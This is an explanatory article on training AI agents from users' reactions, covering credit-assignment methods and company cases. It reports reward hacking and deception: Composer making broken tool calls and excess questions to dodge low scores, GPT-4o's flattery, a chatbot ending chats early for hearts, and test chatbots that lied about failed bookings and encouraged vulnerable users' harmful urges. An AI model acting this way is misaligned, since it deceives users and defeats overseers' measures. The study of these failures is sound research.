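Suppose in one of the four attempts at the billing exercise, the agent moves refunds to the new service but sends them in the wrong currency. The attempt fails, and every action in it gets an advantage of −1.73. The method then adds corrections for individual actions to this shared score. If the refund check results in a correction of −0.5 for the edit that set the currency, that edit ends up at −2.23, while unrelated work on card charges stays at −1.73. An action in a failed attempt can also get a positive correction. For example, if the agent in a household task finds the right egg but puts it in the wrong place, finding the egg can get a positive correction and placing it a negative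 one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| One score for every action | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Credit from checks, with links to random actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| A direct reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
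| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The random links, used as a control, credited the same number of actions but almost eliminated the gain, so it matters which actions get the credit. Rewarding the checks directly, without the full method, produced about two-thirds of VICT's improvement. The best competing method on ALFWorld scored 91.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so VICT's lead there is modest. On WebShop, the best competitor scored 76.2%.

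The tasks were also much shorter than the billing job, with at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. A link between an action and a check means only that the action affected something the check uses, not that the action caused the result.

Preparing a verifier took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work per domain, which seems reasonable when thousands of attempts use the same one. Deployed traces usually have no such verifier, which is the greater obstacle. A merge or a thumbs down doesn't come with a list of checks, and nobody can change one part of the user's judgement and recalculate the rest. Li and colleagues say their method is less suited to judges that form an overall impression, or to verifiers that depend on hidden information.

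If the billing company added a check for repeated charges after the complaints came in, it could apply that check to the stored code. But the fault would still be an omission, so the final submission might be the only action to link it to. VICT also measures the credit for each check against other attempts at the same task. It sets the correction to zero when there are fewer than two attempts to compare, as would happen here because the developer asked for the migration only once.

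## How can different kinds of signal be combined?

The signals about the first session of the billing job seem to conflict because they concern different things. The tests, which covered old behaviour, passed. The reviewer complained about refunds. The developer judged the change as a whole and merged it once the agent had fixed the refunds. A policy gradient update needs one number for each action, and the obvious way to get it is to take a weighted sum of the signals.

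### What goes wrong with a weighted sum

Suppose the company scores each signal +1 or −1, gives the most weight to the month-end charges, and compares two migrations. In one, the agent works carefully but annoys the reviewer with a long list of questions. In the other, the agent works quickly and pleases the reviewer, but its code charges some customers twice.

| Signal | Weight | Careful migration | Quick migration |
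|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Reviewer's reply | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Merge | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Month-end charges | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **0** |
| **Total before month end** | | **2** | **4** |

The complete totals rank the migrations correctly, but the quick one is ahead until the month-end run. If the company trains before then, that run's weight has no effect, whether it is 4 or 40. Dividing each total by the weights of the signals that have arrived doesn't help either, since the scores become 0.5 and 1. The company could fill the gap with a prediction, but then it depends on a surrogate. Mixing old and new jobs also distorts the comparison, because two flawless migrations would score 8 and 4 if only one had been through a month end.

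Frequent signals can also outweigh rare ones. Suppose the company adds 0.1 for every tool call that runs without an error. The billing job's 137 calls could then add 13.7 points, while all the other signals together can add at most 8. A migration that causes double charges scores 8 points lower (−4 instead of +4), so an agent could make up the difference by reading 80 extra files.

Averaging the tool scores removes that incentive, but rare faults still have little effect on the total. A rating that is positive half the time has a standard deviation of 1. If 1% of jobs have double charges, that signal has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two signals are independent and equally weighted, double charges account for about 4% of the variance in the total. The company could give double charges five times the weight, but a false report of one would then also count five times as much.

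Several signals may have the same cause. A pleased reply, no further complaints and a merge can all follow from one reviewer's impression of the code, which could itself come from the agent's reassuring summary. If each signal alone would double the odds that the work is good, three independent signals would multiply the odds by eight, but three that come from the same impression might only double them.

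### Scores and corrections from whatever comes next

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, get two kinds of training signal from the same reaction. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. Each new request to the model contains whatever followed its last action, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. The system uses this as follows:

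1. A judge model reads the action and what followed, and votes +1, −1 or 0. If it votes several times, the majority decides. This is the score.
2. The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't. "You should have checked the file first" does, and the judge turns it into a hint of one to three sentences.
3. The trainer adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how probable the same model would now find each token at each point in its response.
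4. The score pushes the whole response up or down, and the hint pushes individual tokens. The trainer adds the two losses with equal weight. If there is no hint, only the score counts.

There is only one response to each request, so the trainer uses the score itself as the advantage. For the hint, it looks at the four tokens that the model originally found most likely at each point. The advantage of a token v is

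A_v = w_v × clip(log π(v | prompt and hint) − log π(v | prompt), −1, 1)

where w_v is the token's share of the probability of those four.

Suppose the agent ended the first billing session with "The migration is complete", and the judge turns the reviewer's complaint into the hint "Refunds also have to move to the new service." After "The migration is", the model originally gave "complete" a probability of 0.8 and "partly" 0.1. With the hint, those probabilities become 0.3 and 0.6. If the four tokens account for nearly all the probability, "complete" gets an advantage of about −0.78 and "partly" gets +0.10. Without the limit of 1, "partly" would get +0.18. A score of −1 would have discouraged every word in the message equally.

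This is more precise, but it applies to the message just before the complaint, and the edits that left refunds on the old service came earlier. Each of those edits was followed by a tool's output, and the judge is instructed to score an action positively if the tool returned no error. So saving the faulty retry code would probably get +1, as would most of the session's other 45 or so actions, and the complaint would count against only one. The double charges wouldn't count at all, because they come three weeks after the action that caused them.

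The judge's instructions also count any request for a change as negative feedback, whereas the Qwen Team's instructions count a new preference as neutral, so the two systems could label the same message differently.

The two signals worked better together than separately. Wang and colleagues set up three users with different preferences. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent satisfied a user's preference in its first response three times in a row.

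| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes instead of training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints alone did poorly, presumably because many reactions don't contain a hint. With a separate model for each user, the combined method was no faster than keeping notes.

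The choice of hint also mattered. The judge writes up to three hints, and the trainer picks the one that leaves the most of the model's likely tokens still likely, because a large change in which tokens are likely makes training unstable. With a larger model, training took 12.5 sessions with this method, compared with 16.1 when the trainer picked hints at random. But the method may favour mild corrections over ones that ask for a very different response.

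Another language model simulated all three users, and the tasks were school maths problems. The preferences were also easy to measure. Grading counted as too brief if it had fewer than 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" The experiment shows that an agent can quickly learn a consistent style from a user who always asks for it, but we can't infer much about real users who change their minds or miss faults. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious feedback could poison a model that learns from it directly.

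They also tested a plain sum on prepared tasks, adding the final result to the judge's score for each step. This raised the success rate from 0.19 to 0.25 on maths problems with tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks in graphical interfaces, where training and test tasks overlapped. So a sum can work when every attempt gets a final result, but in deployment that result is usually missing.

### Different updates for different feedback

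Real users give usable feedback less often than simulated users do. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model check users' first reactions in two collections of conversations, one with real users and one with simulated users. The model counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, actionable and helpful in diagnosing the problem. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks and real users on 50.4%. When the researchers matched the two collections by type of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%.

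A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. For example, the reviewer might write, "Refunds still go through the old service. Please put the refund code in its own file. And can you draft release notes for last week?" A score of −1 for the whole message would lose most of this information. Li and colleagues split a message into separate comments and sort each one by comparing it with the original task. V(x) is the set of fully acceptable responses to task x, and V(x; c) is the subset that also satisfies comment c.

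- If V(x; c) = V(x), every acceptable response has to satisfy the comment. They call this a Fix. Any complete migration has to include refunds.
- If V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, the comment picks out some acceptable responses. This is a Spec, such as putting the refund code in its own file.
- Anything else is Null, including unclear comments and new requests such as the release notes.

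Nobody can list every acceptable response, so in practice a language model makes this judgement from written rules.

Each kind then gets its own treatment. The original model's weights stay fixed, and training adds two small sets of weights. One set, the Generalist, learns from Fixes. It learns to respond without the comment as the original model would have responded with it, while staying close to the original model otherwise:

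loss = KL(Generalist ‖ original model shown the Fix) + λ × KL(Generalist ‖ original model without it)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how strongly the second part counts.

The other set, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It reads a task and the Generalist's response, then writes either KEEP or APPLY followed by instructions for a revision. For example, it might learn that long migrations need separate files but short scripts don't. Neither set learns from Null comments.

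In real conversations, about 19% of comments were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that about half of real feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The test for a Fix is stricter, because every acceptable answer has to satisfy the comment, and the two studies used different conversations. By either estimate, much of what users say shouldn't change how an agent treats other users.

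Li and colleagues trained the model Ministral3-14B on simulated feedback, which raised its average score on new tasks from 49.8 to 53.2. Training on the whole message with a similar method lowered the score to 48.7. With real feedback, accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 65.9% to 69.7%, but the win rate against the original responses to real users' requests rose by only about 1 point.

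Removing parts of the method made it perform worse. Training the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs lowered the score on simulated feedback by about 2 points. Training the Specialist without examples of KEEP reduced accuracy at following instructions to 57.6%, well below the untrained model, presumably because the Specialist learned to revise responses that were already fine. A company that trains only on complaints could have the same problem, because its data contains few examples of work to leave alone.

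The model being trained also sorts the comments and produces the training targets, so its misunderstandings can affect both. The method was tested on chat responses, not on agents' long tasks. If a reviewer confidently asks for something wrong, the method could classify the request as a Fix and train the mistake into the model's default behaviour.

### Learning without changing the weights

A company can write feedback down for the agent to look up, instead of training on it. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using 97 customer-service tasks from τ-bench's banking section. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later attempts.

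The agent received one of two kinds of feedback. A verdict told it only whether the attempt had succeeded. If it had failed, the agent could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. A correction also gave it the verified sequence of actions after a failure. In a third condition, the agent had no memory, but in all three it could search about 700 documents of bank policy. The agent made four attempts at every task. These are the results for Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own servers:

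| | No memory | Verdicts | Verdicts and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Successes repeated on the next attempt | Not reported | 88% | 65% |

Corrections helped most with tasks the agent couldn't otherwise do. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with verdicts alone. That makes sense, since an agent that is only told repeatedly that a migration failed doesn't learn that the retry code needs a check. The agent repeated its successes at a lower rate with corrections than with verdicts, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Most of the tasks it solved with verdicts were ones it could already solve without memory, so they were probably easier to repeat.

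Other models can also use the rules that one model writes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it used rules that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, had written from corrections, which was more than with rules it had written itself. This helps a company that releases new versions every few hours, because a rule about repeated charges would still be useful to the next version. An engineer can also read a bad rule and delete it, which is much harder with a bad update to the weights.

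But in this experiment, the benchmark's own checker supplied every verdict and correction immediately and without errors. With noisier verdicts, the results could be much worse. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 6.4%, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time. About 58 successful attempts and 94 failed ones would get a positive verdict, so about 62% of the approaches the agent recorded as successful would actually have failed.

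Tablan and colleagues left noisy feedback out of their study. They ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. They also gave the agent the same tasks four times, so the experiment measured how well it handles recurring problems, not new ones.

### Turning a trace into a task that can be repeated

A company can also use the signals to write better tasks instead of combining them into a score. Brown (2026), head of applied research at the training company Prime Intellect, recommends this in the talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*. Traces show what users ask for and where agents fail, even if they don't measure how good the work was. Engineers can turn those failures into tasks, train the model on them and release it again.

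In the billing job, the company would turn both faults into tests and use the merge only to help choose which jobs to rebuild, so it wouldn't have to weigh merges against double charges.

To do this, the company first has to restore the agent's starting point. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, do it without access to the original repository:

1. A program goes through the trace in order and recovers the earliest version of each file that the agent read or changed. It leaves out files that the agent created.
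2. A second agent adds missing files and software, without solving the task.
3. A judge model rejects workspaces that don't contain enough to work on.
4. A model combines the user's requests into one task, or writes new tasks for the same files. For new tasks, another agent writes the tests.

This produced 37,300 workspaces. A stronger model then attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on the attempts that passed every test. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose by 11.9 points. Training on the new attempts worked far better than imitating the original traces, although some of the difference may come from the stronger model. The new tests can also be wrong in all the ways other verifiers can.

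*Trace2Eval* (2026) adds a check that repeats the agent's recorded tool calls in the rebuilt workspace and compares the results with the originals. If they differ, the method corrects the workspace and tries again, typically up to three times.

When no test is possible, a judge model can review an attempt using information the agent didn't have. A judge given the month-end records, for instance, would have reason to check the retry code. Brown says that judges can often recognise reward hacking that people also find obvious in hindsight, but that this doesn't prevent it during training. He suggests doing short training runs on each new task to see what the model learns to exploit, then fixing the task. He also wants experts to decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, which seems sensible when the scoring rule is loose.

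### What a rebuilt task leaves out

Few jobs pass a strict version of this process. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and ended up with 109 tasks, or 0.97%. They kept 9 of the 784 sessions from a payments company's code. They rejected sessions whose main result depended on live services, private credentials or deployment. Other requirements, such as public code and several user messages, ruled out some sessions too, so the 0.97% doesn't measure how many can be rebuilt. But a company that trained only on the remaining tasks would see little of the work where agents touch real systems.

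Even those that remain leave out part of what users wanted. The original solutions passed the new scoring only about 78% of the time. Roughly 35% of the missed goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change or finding the cause of a fault before editing, and finished code can't show whether the agent did these things.

The user also has to be simulated. In SWE-Together, a language model plays the user. It follows the requests in the original session but times them to suit the new attempt. People who compared its conversations with real ones picked the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. This suggests that its messages are realistic, but it doesn't show that a real user would have objected to the same things. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent or edit files. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users from 89 recorded sessions and starts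 some tasks partway through, with the earlier conversation as history.

Another obstacle is that real websites don't work as training environments, because they require logins, limit requests and can't be reset (*CUA-Gym*, 2026). Researchers therefore build copies of them. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules about an environment from traces and uses a language model to simulate the environment's responses.

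A copy of an app can look right and still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Chinese delivery app. When a user taps "Disable quick pay", the real app asks for confirmation and leaves the setting on. A copy built with an earlier method turned the setting off immediately. A test that checked only the final setting passed, so an agent trained on the copy would learn to stop one step too early.

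Researchers built copies of 50 apps from recordings of people completing tasks, then replayed the recordings in each copy to find where it behaved differently from the original. On a test set, 91.1% of the recorded tasks behaved correctly throughout, compared with 59.8% for the best earlier method. Agents trained in the copies checked by replay kept 94.0% of their improvement when they moved to real phones. Agents kept only 54.7% when the copies had been checked with tests from the same process that built them.

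Still, recordings only show what happened while someone was recording. Trace2World sensibly avoids inventing features by leaving out any behaviour that its recordings don't support. But the payment service never timed out during the three recorded sessions of the billing job, so a copy that matched those traces perfectly would never time out either, and the faulty retry code would pass every time. The company has to learn about the timeouts from the month-end run and add them to the copy.

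## What happened when companies trained on users' reactions?

Training on real users avoids the gaps in a copied environment, and a few companies have published results from trying it. Cursor trained two models this way: Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit, and Composer, its coding agent. OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users to train an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days. Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write advertisements, using records of which ads people had clicked.

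| | Reaction used in training | When it comes | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Whether the developer accepts a suggestion | Within seconds | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work, including its edits | Within an hour | About 5 hours |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs up or down | Usually soon after the answer | Five major updates in about a year |
| AdLlama | Whether people click | Within seconds, but each text needs at least 2,000 views | Only one round of training |

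Only Composer works through long tasks with many actions. The other three mostly produce short text that people judge as a whole, so credit assignment is much less of a problem for them.

### Tab and the value of suggesting nothing

Cursor Tab runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the developer will do next. A good model therefore has to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong.

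A company can train a second model to predict whether the developer will accept a suggestion, and hide those with a low chance of acceptance. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot had such a filter. It used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid anything that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted its Tab model to make this decision itself, because that model already had a detailed representation of the code.

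Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show those suggestions and hide the rest. Cursor can set any other threshold c by using a reward of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection. Without the penalty for rejection, the average reward would never be negative, so the model could never increase its reward by withholding a suggestion. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

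The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions, and developers accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new model would make 79, and developers would accept about 30 and reject about 49. The simplified reward would roughly double, almost entirely because the model would make fewer suggestions that developers reject.

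Cursor reported these figures itself, without error bars, though random error should be tiny with this much data. They don't measure whether the accepted code was correct or how long it lasted. The model can also learn little about situations where it nearly always stays silent, because it gets almost no new reactions there, even if its suggestions would now be good. Cursor could compare the hidden predictions with what developers typed instead, but Jain doesn't describe doing this.

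Still, developers' reactions to suggestions are unusually easy to learn from, because developers judge one suggestion at a time, within seconds, and every suggestion shown gets a label.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's training cycle starts in the editor, where software turns users' interactions into signals. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, convert the users' responses into rewards and use these to calculate new weights. They then run the new version on their test suites, including CursorBench, and release it if it isn't significantly worse at anything.

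In Sequoia Capital's interview, Federico Cassano explains that Cursor teaches the model reasoning and tool use on prepared tasks before training it on users' reactions, because people won't use a bad agent and so can't give feedback on it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides some of the infrastructure, adds that trainers can attempt a prepared task 16 or even 128 times and a failure wastes only computing time, whereas a failed live attempt gives a real user a bad experience.

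Live training is also inefficient, because processors sit idle while each large batch of fresh data comes in. Cassano says Cursor is shortening the cycle while it works out the right training settings, but will have to lengthen the cycle again as the agent takes on longer tasks.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of the agent, the new version's edits persisted 2.28% more often. Its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for responses. Jackson and colleagues report no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates, and don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points.

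If 20% of users' messages express dissatisfaction, as in the Qwen Team's conversations, and the 3.13% drop is relative, the rate would fall to 19.4%. Cursor would need about 64,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and more if the same users sent many of them. Cursor probably had that many, so the improvement may well be real, but it is small. Some of it could also come from the shorter wait, since people may complain less about a faster agent.

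### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Tab can always score zero by suggesting nothing, which is useful because a bad suggestion is worse than none. Composer learned two ways to get a similar result, neither of which Cursor had intended.

The first involved invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example that contained one, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail.

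Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. A genuine attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while an example with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely, which indirectly makes broken calls more likely. This can happen without the model planning anything, although Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate. They fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and giving them a negative reward.

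In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from its edits, and a question contains no code for a user to reject. This was harder to fix than the first exploit because Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise all questions.

A well-designed reward would penalize asking too many questions as much as asking too few. This one never did, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. They don't explain the quirk, but the reward may not have accounted for the user's time. If every question scores zero, the tenth lowers the agent's reward no more than the first. Without a fix, the agent would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

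The same exploit could have improved one of Cursor's headline figures, the share of edits that persist. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, of which 60 are safe and 40 are risky. If 95% of the safe edits and 60% of the risky ones persist, the overall rate is 81%. If the agent asks a question instead of making each risky edit, the rate rises to 95%, although the agent has done less of the work. The persistence rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many edits each version of the agent made.

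### GPT-4o and the thumbs up

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Willison (2025) picked out a Reddit post by someone whose business idea was literally "shit on a stick". ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised them to invest $30,000. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act impulsively.

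OpenAI was training ChatGPT with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs are added to the primary signal with a weight of 0.4, the honest answer wins by 1.20 to 1.16. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.34 to 1.30. Starting from a weight of zero, two changes that each have the effect of adding 0.3 would be harmless separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

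OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The model did well on offline tests, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted them over the testers. A/B tests rely partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so they were a poor check on a model that OpenAI had just trained to get more of those ratings.

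By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results were good.

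We don't know how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. Research on other models also gives some reason not to blame user feedback for all sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training to see whether they abandoned correct answers when a user objected, agreed with users' stated opinions, or were too validating when giving personal advice.

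After the models learned to imitate example responses, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase came in the final stage of training OLMo 3, which used verifiable rewards. That model agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training, 81.8% after it, and 93.5% after the final stage. This is one result from one model, but it suggests that replacing users with verifiers doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy.

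However, Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause of the GPT-4o update's sycophancy. The preference data for the models they studied didn't come from such ratings in a live chatbot. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also been through all the usual training stages, so sycophancy from earlier stages can't by itself explain why the update was worse.

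### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta's tool suggests variations on an advertisement's text, and the advertiser chooses which to use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how AdLlama was trained to write variations that more people would click. Advertisers ultimately want sales, but purchases are so rare that the sales rate is very noisy, so the researchers used clicks as a proxy.

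Before Meta offered AI-written text, advertisers had often tested several of their own texts for the same advertisement, with the same image and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and, in each pair, labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. Meta therefore had real users' reactions to several attempts at the same task, which the billing job lacks.

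About 7 million pairs went into training a reward model, which gives each text a score r so that

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The researchers then used PPO to train AdLlama to write high-scoring texts. They subtracted a penalty from the score for length, because the model tended to write too much, and another for moving away from the starting model.

The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noisy labels may explain much of the error. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views, the minimum for inclusion. The better text would get the higher measured rate only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would be marked wrong on over a third of such pairs. Meta's system also searches for the best-performing text during the test,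 so the texts may not reach the same kinds of people.

After a certain number of training steps, AdLlama's text also became repetitive or irrelevant, even though its scores kept rising. The researchers therefore monitored training with a second reward model, which had learned from different data, and asked people to judge a small number of texts. They used both checks to choose which version to release.

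In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week trial in which it randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.7% to 13.2%, so the benefit could be tiny or large.

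Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions. But Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so having more to choose from may explain some of the extra clicks. The trial also didn't measure purchases. If the new text attracted curious people who didn't intend to buy anything, clicks could rise without sales increasing.

This is stronger evidence than Cursor's, because Jiang and colleagues describe the experiment in full and give its margins of error, though all of them worked at Meta when they did it. The experiment also involved less risk of reward hacking against users, because AdLlama learned from old advertisements written by people rather than from reactions to its own text. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it on those reactions next, to help it keep up with trends.

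### Do real users catch reward hacking?

Cursor accepts that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but argues that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a prepared task gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues write that with real users, each attempted reward hack "essentially becomes a bug report", because users are trying to get something done and object when the model cheats.

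This underestimates what developers can do with prepared tasks, where the Qwen Team's monitor caught plenty of cheating. But users do notice some failures. A developer whose agent keeps making broken tool calls can see that the work isn't getting done. The GPT-4o episode also partly supports Cursor, because OpenAI's own tests missed the problem and it became obvious within three days of the release.

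The problem is that the same reactions have to serve as both the reward and the warning of reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Users' thumbs ratings and the A/B test both favoured the GPT-4o update, and users reported the problem by other means, such as posts on Reddit. Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, so even Cursor's own example doesn't show that users would have reported the problem.

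Meta's chatbot provides clearer evidence, because real users rewarded an exploit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the chatbot to get more "Love" reactions, the hearts users can leave on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so the researchers trained a model to predict which messages would. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

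| | No weight on Love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

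The goodbyes were only a small part of the change. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, which users may really have liked. But the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues discovered the goodbyes by reading responses. Anyone who looked only at users' reactions would have chosen the version that said goodbye most often.

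An earlier experiment shows that the effects could be much worse. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots over several rounds on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

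In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from descriptions of the users and to encourage only them.

Even such a small group is enough to make manipulation score higher. Suppose each user gives +1 for the answer they like and −1 for the other. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while one that gives the 2% the manipulative answer they like, and everyone else sensible advice, scores 1. The manipulative version would look slightly better in an A/B test. The other 98% of users wouldn't report the manipulative answers because they would never see them.

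Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This filtering helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

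The researchers gave the simulated users these weaknesses, and often gave the chatbot a description that made the susceptible ones easy to spot, though the result held when the description didn't call them gullible. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Later evidence from GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot shows that training on real reactions can produce flattery and unnecessary goodbyes, but not that it has taught a released model to single out vulnerable people. Such targeting would be hard to detect from average ratings because it raises them.

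The people most affected may be the least likely to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, cites reports of people who became detached from reality while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. According to relatives who read the conversations, these users took ordinary supportive language as confirmation that they were right.

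Some users recognise flattery and decide not to put up with it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found people who had stopped talking to the chatbot except for practical tasks. One wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

If users who dislike a chatbot's flattery stop using it, the company no longer gets their ratings. Suppose 80 of 100 users don't mind the flattery and approve of 90% of the answers, while the other 20 dislike it and approve of 30%. The overall approval rate is 78%. If those 20 leave, it rises to 90%, even though the model hasn't changed.
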